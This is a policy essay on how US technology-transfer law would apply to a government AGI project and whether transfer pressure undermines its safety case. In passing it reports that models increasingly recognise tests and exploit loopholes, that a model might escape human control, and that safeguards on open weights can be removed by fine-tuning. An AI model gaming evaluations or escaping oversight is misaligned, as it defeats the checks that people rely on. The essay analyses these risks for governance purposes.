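The Landsat satellites have taken pictures of the Earth's land surface since 1972. Farmers, geologists, mapmakers and climate researchers use the images. Congress passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act in 1984 to move the programme to private operation. In 1985 EOSAT, a joint venture of two large American companies, took over running the existing satellites and selling their images.

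The same Act prohibited the government from selling its weather satellites. Congress can make an exception when it thinks a technology is too important to commercialise, and it could make one for an AGI.

EOSAT charged up to about $4,400 for an image and restricted copying. Many university researchers could no longer afford to study large areas or long periods. Commercial demand was too weak to pay for new satellites, and the government was reluctant to keep subsidising them. In 1989 the government nearly switched off the two working satellites because nobody had budgeted for them.

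Congress gave up on the policy in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. It found that full commercialisation could not be achieved in the foreseeable future and that the cost of images had held back scientific research. The military had also found the images useful in the Gulf War. The new law put the next satellite under government management, although EOSAT's successor kept running the old ones until 2001.

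Prices then fell sharply. The government sold images from Landsat 7, which it launched in 1999, for about $600 each, and in 2008 it began giving away the whole archive. Sales in the best year had not averaged much more than 50 images a day. Within a few years of the change, users were downloading more than 5,000 a day. Faster internet connections and cheaper computers must have helped, but such a large jump suggests that price had been a serious obstacle.

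A frontier model that a company offered only over the internet would resemble Landsat in many ways. Customers would depend on equipment they did not control, so the government could change the operator, the price or the rules without having to recover anything from them. Publishing the weights instead would give users their own copies, and they would no longer need the operator. The weights would then be more like an old Landsat image, which a user can keep and share whatever happens to the satellite.

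A frontier model would probably not face the weak demand that Landsat did, since AI companies already have many paying customers. Returning Landsat to public control also made its data far more widely available. If Congress took an AI model back from a company because too few scientists could afford it, the government might well give it away next.

### Software from the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is one of the most secretive parts of the US government, but it has published some of its software. In 2011 it gave a database called Accumulo to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. The NSA had based Accumulo on a design published by Google, and added labels to each piece of data so that analysts would see only what they had permission to see.

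In 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a tool for working out what a program does when its source code isn't available. Security researchers use it to study malicious software. WikiLeaks had published documents that named the tool two years earlier. The agency benefited from the release because outside programmers found bugs and added features. It could also hope to recruit people who already knew how to use the tool.

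In 2012 a group that included former NSA employees who had worked on Accumulo founded Sqrrl, which sold an enhanced version of the database and later focused on detecting intruders in computer networks. Amazon's cloud computing business bought Sqrrl in 2018. The founders did not need an exclusive licence for Accumulo because anyone could already use the code. Their advantage was that they knew it better than almost anybody else.

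A government AI project could lose staff in the same way. If it published its training software, its engineers could leave and sell improved versions without needing a licence.

The NSA's releases are a weaker precedent for publishing a frontier model. The agency released general-purpose tools but kept its intelligence and its methods for breaking into computers secret. It had good reason to. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, a break-in tool stolen from the agency, and others soon used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many users had not installed it.

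An AI project could similarly publish its testing software and withhold the weights. Separating the model's safe uses from its dangerous ones would be much harder, because the same weights that help a programmer fix security flaws can help an attacker find them.

### What the government could take back

These cases are not a representative sample, and none of them involved anything as capable as an AGI. They are still useful for comparing how the government might try to reverse different kinds of transfer:

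| Type of transfer | Closest earlier case | What the government could do later |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells online access, and the government keeps the weights | Landsat | Change the operator or end access, though customers would keep what the model had already produced |
| One company gets the weights under an exclusive licence | USEC | End the licence and demand deletion, but it might not find every copy |
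| The project publishes the weights | Accumulo and Ghidra | Stop providing updates, but it could not recall existing copies |
| Researchers leave to start a company | Sqrrl | Enforce secrecy rules and confidentiality agreements, but the researchers would keep their general expertise |

The first option gives the government the most control, if its contract lets it change the terms. Online access is still risky, because a customer could misuse the model before anyone noticed, or use its answers to train a copy.

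Taking a technology back can also be slow. Congress took eight years to abandon the commercialisation of Landsat, and it was almost another nine before the government was running the old satellites again. Researchers could put up with expensive satellite images for that long, but a dangerous AI model could do great harm in a few weeks. To be able to withdraw a model, the government would need to have that power in the contract from the start and be ready to use it without waiting for a new law.

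## On what grounds could the project refuse to transfer its models?

The government may not be able to take back a model it has released, so its power to refuse release matters. Officials could use their existing discretion to turn down almost any request for a government-owned model, and a company that challenged the refusal in court would have little chance of winning. They have less control over inventions that belong to a contractor. Bayh-Dole has exceptions that let an agency take ownership of such inventions, but ownership alone doesn't keep an invention secret. The project would probably need a new statute to establish a firm rule against releasing an unclassified model.

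### Discretion under the transfer statutes

Under the U.S. Code, the government only has to strive to transfer technology "where appropriate", and scientists only have to help when this is "consistent with mission responsibilities". The agency has a lot of influence over what these phrases mean in practice, because it determines each laboratory's mission. If an agency made preventing the spread of AGI part of a laboratory's mission, the laboratory would have a good reason to refuse most requests for the weights. Work under a CRADA must also be consistent with the laboratory's mission, so the laboratory might not have the authority to sign a CRADA that handed them over.

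The agency has other ways to refuse a CRADA. Under the U.S. Code, an agency "may permit" its laboratories to sign these agreements, so it can withhold permission altogether instead of rejecting or changing agreements one by one. At a contractor-run laboratory, CRADAs must advance the laboratory's programmes, "including any national security mission". Officials must also safeguard sensitive unclassified information, but only if a law, regulation or executive order already protects it.

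President Reagan's 1987 executive order on technology transfer also lets an agency head exclude any technology from the order if transferring it would harm national security. This exception doesn't override the statutes, but the order directs agencies to let laboratory directors approve CRADAs. An agency head could therefore use the exception to keep decisions about AGI at headquarters.

The office that funds the research can also ask to be consulted before the technology is licensed. In his 2024 letter to the national laboratories, Goff wrote that the Energy Department's nuclear energy office expected contractors to consult its leadership and the department's patent counsel before exclusively licensing technology the office had funded. He wanted the technology used widely, but the head of an AI programme could send a similar letter to restrict the technology's use.

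Classification and export controls can block a transfer even if the transfer statutes allow it. So can secrecy orders, which stop inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications.

### Could a rejected applicant win in court?

A company that sued the project for refusing to transfer a model would probably lose. It would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can order an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific action. A duty to "strive where appropriate" to transfer technology is clearly not specific enough.

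The company would have a slightly stronger case if the agency rejected a CRADA, because the agency has to put its reasons in writing. The company could argue that the reasons made no sense, or that officials had ignored something the statute required them to consider, such as the special consideration for small businesses. The government would reply that the statute's phrase "may permit" leaves the decision to the agency and gives judges no standard to apply. Even if the company won, the court would normally tell the agency to reconsider rather than order it to sign.

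Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, so a refusal would be hard to overturn if officials described a plausible security risk. A court could much more easily overturn a refusal that punished a company for its politics. The Act applies to federal agencies, so a company might not be able to sue under it at all if the decision was made by a contractor running a laboratory.

The company might do better to challenge the government's deal with a competitor. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit in which the company Chem Service objected to three CRADAs between an Environmental Protection Agency laboratory and other organisations. Judge Roth wrote that the lower court had dismissed the case because it thought Chem Service's interests were not among those Congress had meant to protect.

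The appeals court disagreed, holding in *Chem Service, Inc. v. Environmental Monitoring Systems Laboratory-Cincinnati* that the company could ask a court to decide whether the agreements were really CRADAs. The CRADA statute excludes procurement contracts, for example, so an agency can't use it simply to buy something. Judge Stapleton dissented on another issue but agreed that the company could bring this question to court.

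If a government AI project refused one company and signed a legally doubtful CRADA with another, the first company could sue to have the agreement set aside, though it still wouldn't get the model. Officials could avoid such lawsuits by refusing everyone, which would be a reason for a general policy against transfer.

A company that already has a CRADA is in a much stronger position, because it can sue to enforce its option on joint inventions. An agency with doubts about a project should therefore refuse before signing.

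### Bayh-Dole's four exceptions

The discretion described so far covers technology that the government controls. When a contractor makes an invention under the standard Bayh-Dole terms, the contractor can elect to own it and then decides who gets a licence. Section 202(a) of the U.S. Code's patent title lets the funding agreement provide otherwise in four situations:

| Exception | When it applies | Would it fit an AGI project? |
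|---|---|---|
| Foreign contractors | The contractor has no place of business in the United States, or a foreign government controls it | Not if the contractors were the leading American AI companies |
| Exceptional circumstances | The agency determines that limiting the contractor's ownership would better promote the Act's objectives | Probably the best fit for most projects, though contractors could challenge it |
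| Intelligence security | An intelligence or counterintelligence authority determines that the limit is necessary to protect the security of its activities | Only if an intelligence agency was involved and could connect ownership to the security of its work |
| Naval propulsion and weapons facilities | The contractor runs an Energy Department facility primarily dedicated to those programmes, and the invention comes from them | Yes for a model built for the weapons programme, but not for one that the same laboratory built with ordinary science funding |

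The last exception could lead to arguments about a general-purpose model. *Use of the standard clauses at § 401.14*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a nonprofit operator 90 days after disclosing an invention to state whether it came from a weapons or naval propulsion programme. If the operator doesn't, the government gets title to the invention. The contracting officer has 60 days to disagree with the operator's answer. If weapons and science programmes had both paid for the training runs, either answer might be reasonable.

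The regulations add two exceptions. One lets the government adjust a contractor's rights if the contractor works on somebody else's CRADA at a government laboratory. The other applies to companies that provide services and don't promote "the commercialization and public availability" of their inventions. An AI company working under a services contract could lose title because it kept its training methods secret, even if the agency also wanted secrecy.

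An agency has to put an exception in the funding agreement, so it normally has to decide before anyone has invented anything. It can also negotiate different terms for new tasks added to an existing agreement. But if a company invented a training method under the standard terms and officials later realised it was dangerous, they couldn't use an exception to take it away.

The exceptions don't determine whether an invention stays secret. Once the government owns an invention, officials can license it to anyone they like under the ordinary rules, or dedicate it to the public. The exceptions also don't cover model weights, which probably aren't inventions.

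A contractor that loses title to an invention can usually keep using it. According to *Policy*, the section of the federal procurement rules on patent rights, the contractor normally gets a free, nonexclusive licence to use the invention worldwide, which extends to its American subsidiaries and affiliates. The agency can revoke the licence to make way for an exclusive licensee, but not in a field where the contractor is already using the invention and making its benefits reasonably accessible to the public. A company could therefore lose ownership of a training method and still use it in the models it sells.

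Taking title to the invention would let the agency decide who else gets a patent licence, or leave the invention unpatented and so avoid publishing how it works. The agency would still need a separate secrecy obligation to stop the contractor from disclosing the method.

### Making an exceptional circumstances determination

Before an agency uses this exception, it must write a determination that states the facts and explains "with specificity" how the new terms would better achieve the Act's objectives. The agency must give the contractor a copy and explain how to appeal. It must also send a copy to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the award, and the department can recommend corrective action. If an agency keeps misusing the exception, a White House procurement office can issue regulations that bar the agency from using it in certain classes of cases.

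The main difficulty for an AGI project is that the Act's objectives are mostly about getting inventions used, so an agency would have to argue that keeping an invention off the market serves the Act. Its best argument might come from the Act's aim of protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions". Letting a careless company build an extremely dangerous model could well count as unreasonable use, although Congress was probably thinking more about companies that abused a patent monopoly.

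An agency can also keep title on national security grounds, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, the contractor regains its right to elect title unless the agency classifies the invention within six months of the contractor reporting it. The Energy Department can also keep title by prohibiting unauthorised dissemination within that period, if it has the legal authority. The Department of Commerce's *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms* (1987) accepted that a security determination could cover more than classified inventions. But a Defense Department contractor that invented an unclassified training method could still wait six months and then claim title to it.

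It is less clear whether large companies have this right. The procurement rules mention only small businesses and nonprofits, while the Commerce Department's regulations apply to contractors of any size.

NIH's *Bayh-Dole Regulations* (2013) give a contractor 30 working days to appeal a determination. The agency head, or someone senior to the official who made the determination, decides the appeal. If the two sides disagree about important facts, the agency holds an informal hearing where the contractor can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The agency should finish this within 45 working days of receiving the appeal and reach a decision within another 30. The contractor then has 60 days to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can reverse or modify the determination.

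Work can go ahead in the meantime. The agency can issue the contract on its own terms, but must change them retroactively if the contractor wins. The project could therefore start on time but might find out a year later that it did not own its most important inventions.

### How the Energy Department has used this power

The Energy Department has relied on exceptional circumstances since the early 1980s, when it used them to keep title to inventions from nuclear waste research (Department of Energy 1983). It argued that private incentives mattered little because the government was paying for nearly all the work and planned to keep paying until the technology was ready to use. An agency that paid for an AGI itself and planned to put it into use could make a similar argument.

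Two years later, Constant told the department's patent lawyers in *Exceptional Circumstances* (1985) that new determinations covered nuclear waste, uranium enrichment, and classified or sensitive technology. The last category originally included some unclassified technology subject to export controls.

The Department of Commerce objected strongly in a letter to the White House procurement office. The Energy Department had said it was in the public interest to "discourage" commercial use of some of these inventions. The Commerce Department replied that Congress had created the exception to help commercialisation, not prevent it. Quoting a Senate report, it said agencies were expected to use the exception "sparingly", for example when an agency planned to fund a product fully and bring it to market itself.

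The Commerce Department also complained that the sensitive technology category was too broad. The original wording would have included antibodies for detecting cancer, and even a narrower version covered powerful superconductors. Commerce thought the Energy Department should examine each invention and ask for a secrecy order if necessary. Taking title to every invention in a field was easier for officials, but contractors then had to argue for each one they wanted back.

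The Commerce Department's argument fit the text of the Act better. But the department asked for a regulation that would ban the exception unless the agency clearly intended to commercialise the technology, and the current rules contain no such ban. The Department of Energy's *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances (DECs)* still lists the 1985 determination among ten current ones. A contractor could revive the Commerce Department's objection in an appeal, most obviously against an agency that openly wanted to keep AGI off the market.

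More recent determinations concern manufacturing and let contractors keep title. One from August 2020 covers quantum information science, and the Department of Energy (2021) applied it to subcontracts at its quantum research centres. The Department of Energy (2021) then issued a determination covering nearly everything its science and energy programmes fund. It requires products based on contractors' inventions to be made substantially in the United States, and the department can take title if they aren't. A Department of Energy addendum extended this determination to the National Nuclear Security Administration.

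The 2021 determination covers a huge range of research in one document, so a single determination for a whole AGI project seems feasible. It also quotes an intelligence assessment that lists AI among the technologies that "warrant extra attention". But as of January 2026, none of the ten determinations was specifically about AI.

Contractors have also successfully resisted the department. IPWatchdog's *DOE’s Misuse of Bayh-Dole’s ‘Exceptional Circumstances’ Provision* (2022), which is highly critical of the department, describes a rule it introduced in late 2021 without public notice. Companies and universities that owned or licensed inventions it had funded had to report any change in their ownership and get approval to keep their rights. Several academic organisations objected, and the department withdrew the rule. An AGI project would probably want a similar rule, since it could stop a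 foreign buyer from acquiring an AI company's rights. The project should expect at least as much resistance to a determination that took away title altogether.

### Sensitive inventions from weapons work

The Energy Department has a separate power over inventions that come from nuclear weapons, naval propulsion and other atomic energy defence work. When the department holds title to such an invention, a contractor can ask for the title, but under the department's *Acquisition Regulations* (2000) it doesn't receive greater rights simply by requesting them.

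Section 7261a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of sensitive technical information*, requires the energy secretary to consider whether giving up title would compromise national security, release sensitive information to unauthorised people, create a conflict of interest, or harm the weapons or naval programmes. The sensitive information can be unclassified if federal law controls its dissemination.

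The secretary has 150 days to decide. If the secretary misses the deadline, the contractor doesn't win automatically, but the secretary must explain the delay to the armed services committees in Congress within 10 days and report again every 30 days until there is a decision. This is much safer for dangerous technology than the open-source rule at the department's laboratories, where a release is approved if officials don't act within two weeks.

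Of the existing transfer rules, section 7261a comes closest to requiring a safety review, but it wouldn't cover most AGI projects. Training a general model for science or economic competition isn't atomic energy defence work, even if the model could help someone design a weapon. The section also covers only inventions, so the secretary wouldn't have to apply its tests before releasing a model's weights.

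### What a founding statute could do

Congress could avoid most of these problems by stating, in the law that sets up the project, that the government owns everything the project produces, including the code and weights. To cover inventions by nonprofits and small businesses, the law would have to cite the Bayh-Dole Act and expressly take precedence over it, because under section 210 of the patent title Bayh-Dole otherwise overrides later laws on those inventions.

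Congress went further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the Manhattan Project's work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and banned patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. The Act revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation for their owners. Inventors had to report such inventions to the Commission. An invention that also had other uses could still be patented, but the patent gave its owner no rights over the restricted uses.

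That last provision would be the most useful one to copy. Hardly any AI training method is useful solely for building an AGI, so a ban like the one on weapons patents would cover very little. But Congress could bar anyone from enforcing a patent against the project's own use of a method, while leaving the owner's ordinary commercial rights alone. It would probably have to compensate the owners, as it did in 1946.

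Patent rules alone wouldn't keep an AGI secret, because a company that can't get a patent can still use or sell what it knows. In 1946 Congress supplemented its patent rules for atomic energy by making the government the owner of fissionable material and restricting the disclosure of atomic information. Model weights are more like the fissionable material than the patents, since anyone who has the weights can use the technology without inventing anything. A founding statute should therefore deal with the weights directly. Congress relaxed the nuclear rules in 1954 to let companies own reactors and patent civilian inventions, so even a strict statute might not last long once an industry wanted access.

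A second option is to exempt the project from the duty to transfer technology. The exemption would need to cover the Stevenson-Wydler Act, the federal rules on sharing code and, if they applied, the Genesis Mission's duties. The Energy Department would also have to leave its technology transfer clause out of the laboratory's contract. Together, these changes would remove the transfer office and the requirement to reward staff for transferring technology. But officials could still choose to license a model.

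The strongest option is to require a safety finding before any transfer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had a version of this for civilian uses. Before the Atomic Energy Commission could license a new use, it had to write a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. It sent the report to the president and then to Congress, and could not issue the license until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the report.

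For an AGI, the finding would have to apply to open-weight releases, CRADAs and private deals for weights as well as patent licences. Otherwise officials or contractors could use whichever route had no review. The statute should assign the finding to someone whose performance isn't judged on technology transfer, and should treat a missed deadline as a refusal. It could also state that no applicant has a right to a transfer, which would make a lawsuit over a refusal even less likely to succeed.

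Under a strict rule, the project might hold back a safe medical model for months while officials reviewed it, and universities could lose access to tools built partly on their own research. Congress could limit the delay by requiring a full finding only for models above some level of capability, but officials would then have to measure capability accurately.

### Transferring part of a model's value

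The project wouldn't have to choose between handing over a model and refusing completely. It could give users some of the benefits in ways that leave it with different amounts of control:

| Form of transfer | What the licensee can do | Can the government revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Send requests to the model and use its answers | Yes, if the contract allows it, but the licensee keeps the answers |
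| Weights limited to one field of use | Run the model itself, with legal permission for one purpose only | It can end the permission, but it might not recover every copy |
| Smaller derived model | Run and perhaps modify a model with fewer abilities | Not if the project publishes the weights |
| Delayed release | Nothing until the release date, then whatever the licence allows | It can extend the delay unless it has promised a date, but it can't recall published weights |

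With a hosted service, officials can monitor requests, block some, and cut off a customer who misuses the model. They can also limit how many requests each customer sends, which would make it harder to train a copy of the model on its answers.

Field-of-use limits are common in patent licences, and they fit the CRADA statute well because the partner's option already covers only a field that the two sides agree on in advance. They are weaker for model weights, because a drug company that held the weights under a licence for drug discovery could secretly use them to write software or break into computers, and the government might never find out. The limit would work better on a hosted service, where officials could at least check what the company asked the model to do.

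The project could make a smaller model by training it on selected answers from the large one, a technique called distillation. It could leave out answers about dangerous subjects, but a small model isn't necessarily safe. A model trained mostly on expert biology, for example, might be more useful to a bioterrorist than a much larger general model. Someone with the smaller model's weights could also train it further and restore some of what the project had left out.

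Delay is most useful when the project knows what it is waiting for. If a model was very good at finding flaws in software, the project could give the makers of important software time to fix theirs before releasing the model. A delay also gives other developers time to build similar models, which could make release less risky, since attackers might already have something as good. But if the project had signed a contract to give a company the model on a fixed date, and the model was still dangerous then, the government would have to release it anyway, break the contract or negotiate a new one.

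The project could also combine these approaches by offering the full model to vetted hospitals as a hosted service, publishing a smaller model for medical research, and deciding each year whether to release anything more. This would give officials a reasonable answer to the complaint that the public was getting nothing for its money. If the annual decision required a new safety finding, the project would keep the weights unless someone made the case for releasing them.

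## Does pressure to transfer weaken the safety case for a government project?

Pressure to transfer weakens the safety case somewhat, mainly if it leads the project to hand over its weights. The safety case is that a public project would build AGI more safely than companies would, because it would race less, guard its model better and put caution ahead of revenue. Giving other organisations copies of the weights would undermine all three benefits, while selling access over the internet would mostly affect the last. But refusing all transfer is also dangerous, because a government with sole control of an AGI would have enormous power.

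### Who makes the safety case

The best-known safety case for a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that AI labs are startups "with all the usual commercial incentives" and that competition could push them to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He thought the United States might need to use up some of its lead to solve safety problems, which is difficult if several labs have to agree to slow down.

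Aschenbrenner emphasized security at least as much. He doubted that a private company could protect its model weights from Chinese spies without help from US intelligence agencies, and thought this was almost reason enough for a government project. He also wanted "a sane chain of command", so that no chief executive would have sole control of something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. But he described his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, and he wasn't confident that a government project would be competent.

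Later writers have put parts of this more strongly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has spies in them. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Ackerman objects that some researchers keep building AI despite thinking it might kill everyone.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) make the clearest statement about revenue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If the companies fail financially, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn them into public agencies, with models "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits". Schneier and Sanders would also drop the goal of building AGI, which they consider fanciful, so their essay supports public ownership of AI more than it supports a state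 AGI project.

Some evidence for the racing argument comes from the companies. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese report of a story in The Information, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff in October 2026 about several possible futures for the industry. In one, the leading labs would merge or pool their results, following the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman preferred an international regulator. He said either plan would require large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI couldn't give ground to its competitors at the moment. This belief suits a chief executive's interests, but it is also what one would expect to hear if the labs were stuck in a race.

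### The objection

The objection from technology transfer can be set out like this:

1. A public project would be safer than private ones largely because it would remove commercial incentives.
2. Transfer law, contractors and partner companies would bring those incentives back.
3. The returning incentives would make the project less careful.
4. A public project would therefore improve safety less than its advocates claim.

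Whether a public project would remove commercial incentives depends heavily on the project. Schneier and Sanders want public management and pay in line with the civil service. Aschenbrenner expected something like a joint venture between the government, AI labs and cloud companies, with the labs working for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He noted that companies make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one, and that the project he expected would be far more privatised than that. Its companies would still have shareholders, so many of the commercial incentives would remain.

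A government project might cut corners even without a licensing office, because governments also have their own reasons to hurry. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility that officials would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead, if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a US national project would probably alarm other countries and could lead China to join the race or threaten sabotage.

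Competition between companies has some safety benefits. Forethought points out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A single project would lose some of these incentives.

However, the security argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The government might guard the weights better than a startup could, even if the project's contractors cared only about money. Commercial incentives would threaten this benefit only if they led the project to give outsiders a copy of the weights or to neglect security.

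Very little of the pressure to transfer technology comes from legal duties. The general instruction to transfer it is too vague to enforce, and the project could avoid or rewrite the firmer duties that come with a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or a Genesis award. Contractors could license training methods they own, but a competitor that licensed them would still have to build its own model.

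Political expectations could matter more, and some come from people who want a public project. Aschenbrenner expected the participating companies to develop civilian uses privately once the initial danger had passed, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. Schneier and Sanders hope that public oversight would make the most important models "open". Neither proposal would keep the technology inside the government permanently.

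Aschenbrenner's plan postpones commercial incentives more than it removes them. The companies would know from the start that they could eventually sell to a very large market, so they would have a reason to argue that the danger had passed, perhaps before it had.

Congress could exempt the project from a transfer statute, but it couldn't legislate away the companies' hopes. Requiring an independent safety finding before any transfer would help more. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts with binding legal power over key decisions, particularly training new models and giving them more permissions. Congress could extend that power to licensing and release. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but warns that an incautious project could damage national security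 more than the status quo does.

Pressure to transfer technology could make the project less careful, most simply by committing it to a delivery date. Suppose the project promises to deliver its next model to a company by 1 June, and in May the testers find strange behaviour that would take three months to investigate. Investigating would delay the model by three months with or without the deal, but with the deal, the delay could also lead to a broken contract, a refund and a complaint to Congress.

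Shorter testing would be especially risky now, since it could easily miss a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it.

But companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did this even though they had plenty of reasons to ship quickly and most of the industry's risk management was voluntary.

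The objection is also weakened by the fact that many of the dangers arise before any transfer. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal or misuse a model that its developer uses only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control before its training is complete. A project that moved slowly through training and internal use would keep much of its safety advantage even if it licensed the model later. Transfer would interfere with those stages mainly if deals signed in advance set the training schedule.

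The conclusion therefore seems right for some transfers but much too strong for others. If the project licensed an old model after moving on to a better one, it would lose little. If it gave its newest weights to five competing companies, each could train the model further, and the race the project was supposed to end could restart from a more dangerous point. All five would also need security as good as the government's.

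### Arguments for wider access

Taxpayers would have paid for the model, which is a good reason to share some of the benefits with them. But it doesn't mean anyone should get the weights, just as paying for nuclear weapons doesn't entitle taxpayers to have them. Taxpayer funding is an especially poor reason to grant an exclusive licence, since the public could then pay twice, first in taxes and then to the licensee.

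A better argument is that a government monopoly might not try hard to serve people. Forethought writes that competition gives companies a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and that a single project would naturally lack it. If AGI could, for example, help people start businesses or get good medical advice, slow or expensive access would harm them.

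*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many further benefits of releasing the weights. Users can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, run it where the internet is unreliable, and use it on confidential data that must stay on their premises. People defending computer networks can run it on their own machines. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open models and so has a commercial interest in them, but these benefits are fairly uncontroversial.

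Outsiders can also find faults that the developer missed or didn't want to mention. Tse and colleagues note that some interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, requires direct access to the weights. Outside checks would probably matter even more for a secretive government project than for a company, because fewer critics would know what the project was doing.

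The most serious argument for transfer is that a state monopoly on AGI could threaten democracy. Forethought thinks a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power, because the project would have no Western competitor with similar systems and would work closely with the president. Fewer independent experts would also be able to discover whether someone had trained the model to be secretly loyal to them. Mainly for these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would be "probably net bad", though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

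Some of Forethought's remedies are forms of technology transfer. Several companies could fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access to them. In a world with several AGI projects, the leader might also have to sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. The competitors would stay behind, but perhaps not so far that the leader could dominate them.

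Forethought admits that such arrangements inside a single project would be a matter of policy, and so easier to abandon than real competition. Existing transfer law wouldn't help much, because it leaves the decision to the same officials whose power needs checking. Someone who mainly fears an authoritarian government should therefore want a much firmer duty to share access. Congress could combine that duty with the firmer ban on releasing weights that someone who mainly fears the spread of dangerous models should want.

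Bringing in other countries might also limit the US government's power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that a US-led partnership of allies and companies could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. But each ally would probably expect a share of the results, so a partnership could increase the pressure to transfer technology.

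Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute distrusts the safety case altogether. He writes that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for political control, often in the name of safety. That pattern is a reason to be sceptical, but AGI could still be as dangerous as its critics think.

### The risks of releasing weights

Tse and colleagues stress that publishing weights is irreversible. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or make users install a fix, whereas a company that hosts its own model can correct a serious flaw for every customer at once.

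Safeguards are also much weaker once other people have the weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that users could remove safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Developers are working on models that resist this, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls such methods promising but early-stage.

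Licensees could also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues describe evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do this. A hospital that fine-tuned a government model on its own records might make it less safe without noticing. A licence could require new safety tests after any fine-tuning, but the government would have to rely on the hospital to carry them out.

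*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights secret doesn't protect a model if customers can retrain it. This is a good reason to control fine-tuning, but not a very good reason to publish weights, because whoever hosts a model can check the training data, watch how customers use the retrained model and switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes different levels of access for different users, notes that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can then reverse it.

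The argument for open weights is stronger when people can already download a similarly capable model, because publishing the government's model would then add little danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. But an AGI project would presumably be trying to build something better than anything available.

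Aschenbrenner opposed publishing the most advanced models because China would get them for free, but he was happy for developers to publish models a couple of years behind. If open models continue to trail the most advanced ones by only months, a two-year wait would often be longer than necessary, since other developers would have published something better in the meantime. It would make more sense to time a model's release by comparing it with what is already public than to fix the delay in advance.

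Tse and colleagues also argue that the risk of deliberate misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. This is reassuring for most open models but not for the project's, because those groups include the hostile governments it would be trying to keep the weights from. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of humans losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, but that could change with an AGI.

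A private licence is safer than publication, because the government can vet the company and write security rules into the contract. But each licensee adds staff and computers to protect, and a thief could steal the technology through whichever is least secure.

### Would hosted access be enough?

Offering the model only as a hosted service would preserve most of the security benefit and still give many people what they want from the model, though not everyone:

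| Who | What they want | Would hosted access satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Most businesses and members of the public | A capable model at a reasonable price | Yes, if the project sells access widely |
| Companies building products on the model | A service they can rely on | Mostly, though the project could change or withdraw the model |
| AI developers | Weights they can train further and sell | No, but some might accept the right to sell customised versions |
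| Interpretability researchers | A look inside the model | No, unless they can also work with the weights under supervision |
| Users with poor internet or data that must stay on site | A copy they can run themselves | No |
| Speakers of neglected languages | A model adapted to their needs | Only if the project adapts it or allows some fine-tuning |
| Foreign governments | AI that the United States can't switch off | No |
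| People worried about concentrated power | A check on the government | Barely |

The researchers are probably the easiest of the dissatisfied groups to help. The project could invite them to study the weights on its own computers, with no way to take a copy. That would be inconvenient and would exclude some good researchers, but it would preserve much of the benefit of outside scrutiny. The project would also have to let the researchers publish unflattering results.

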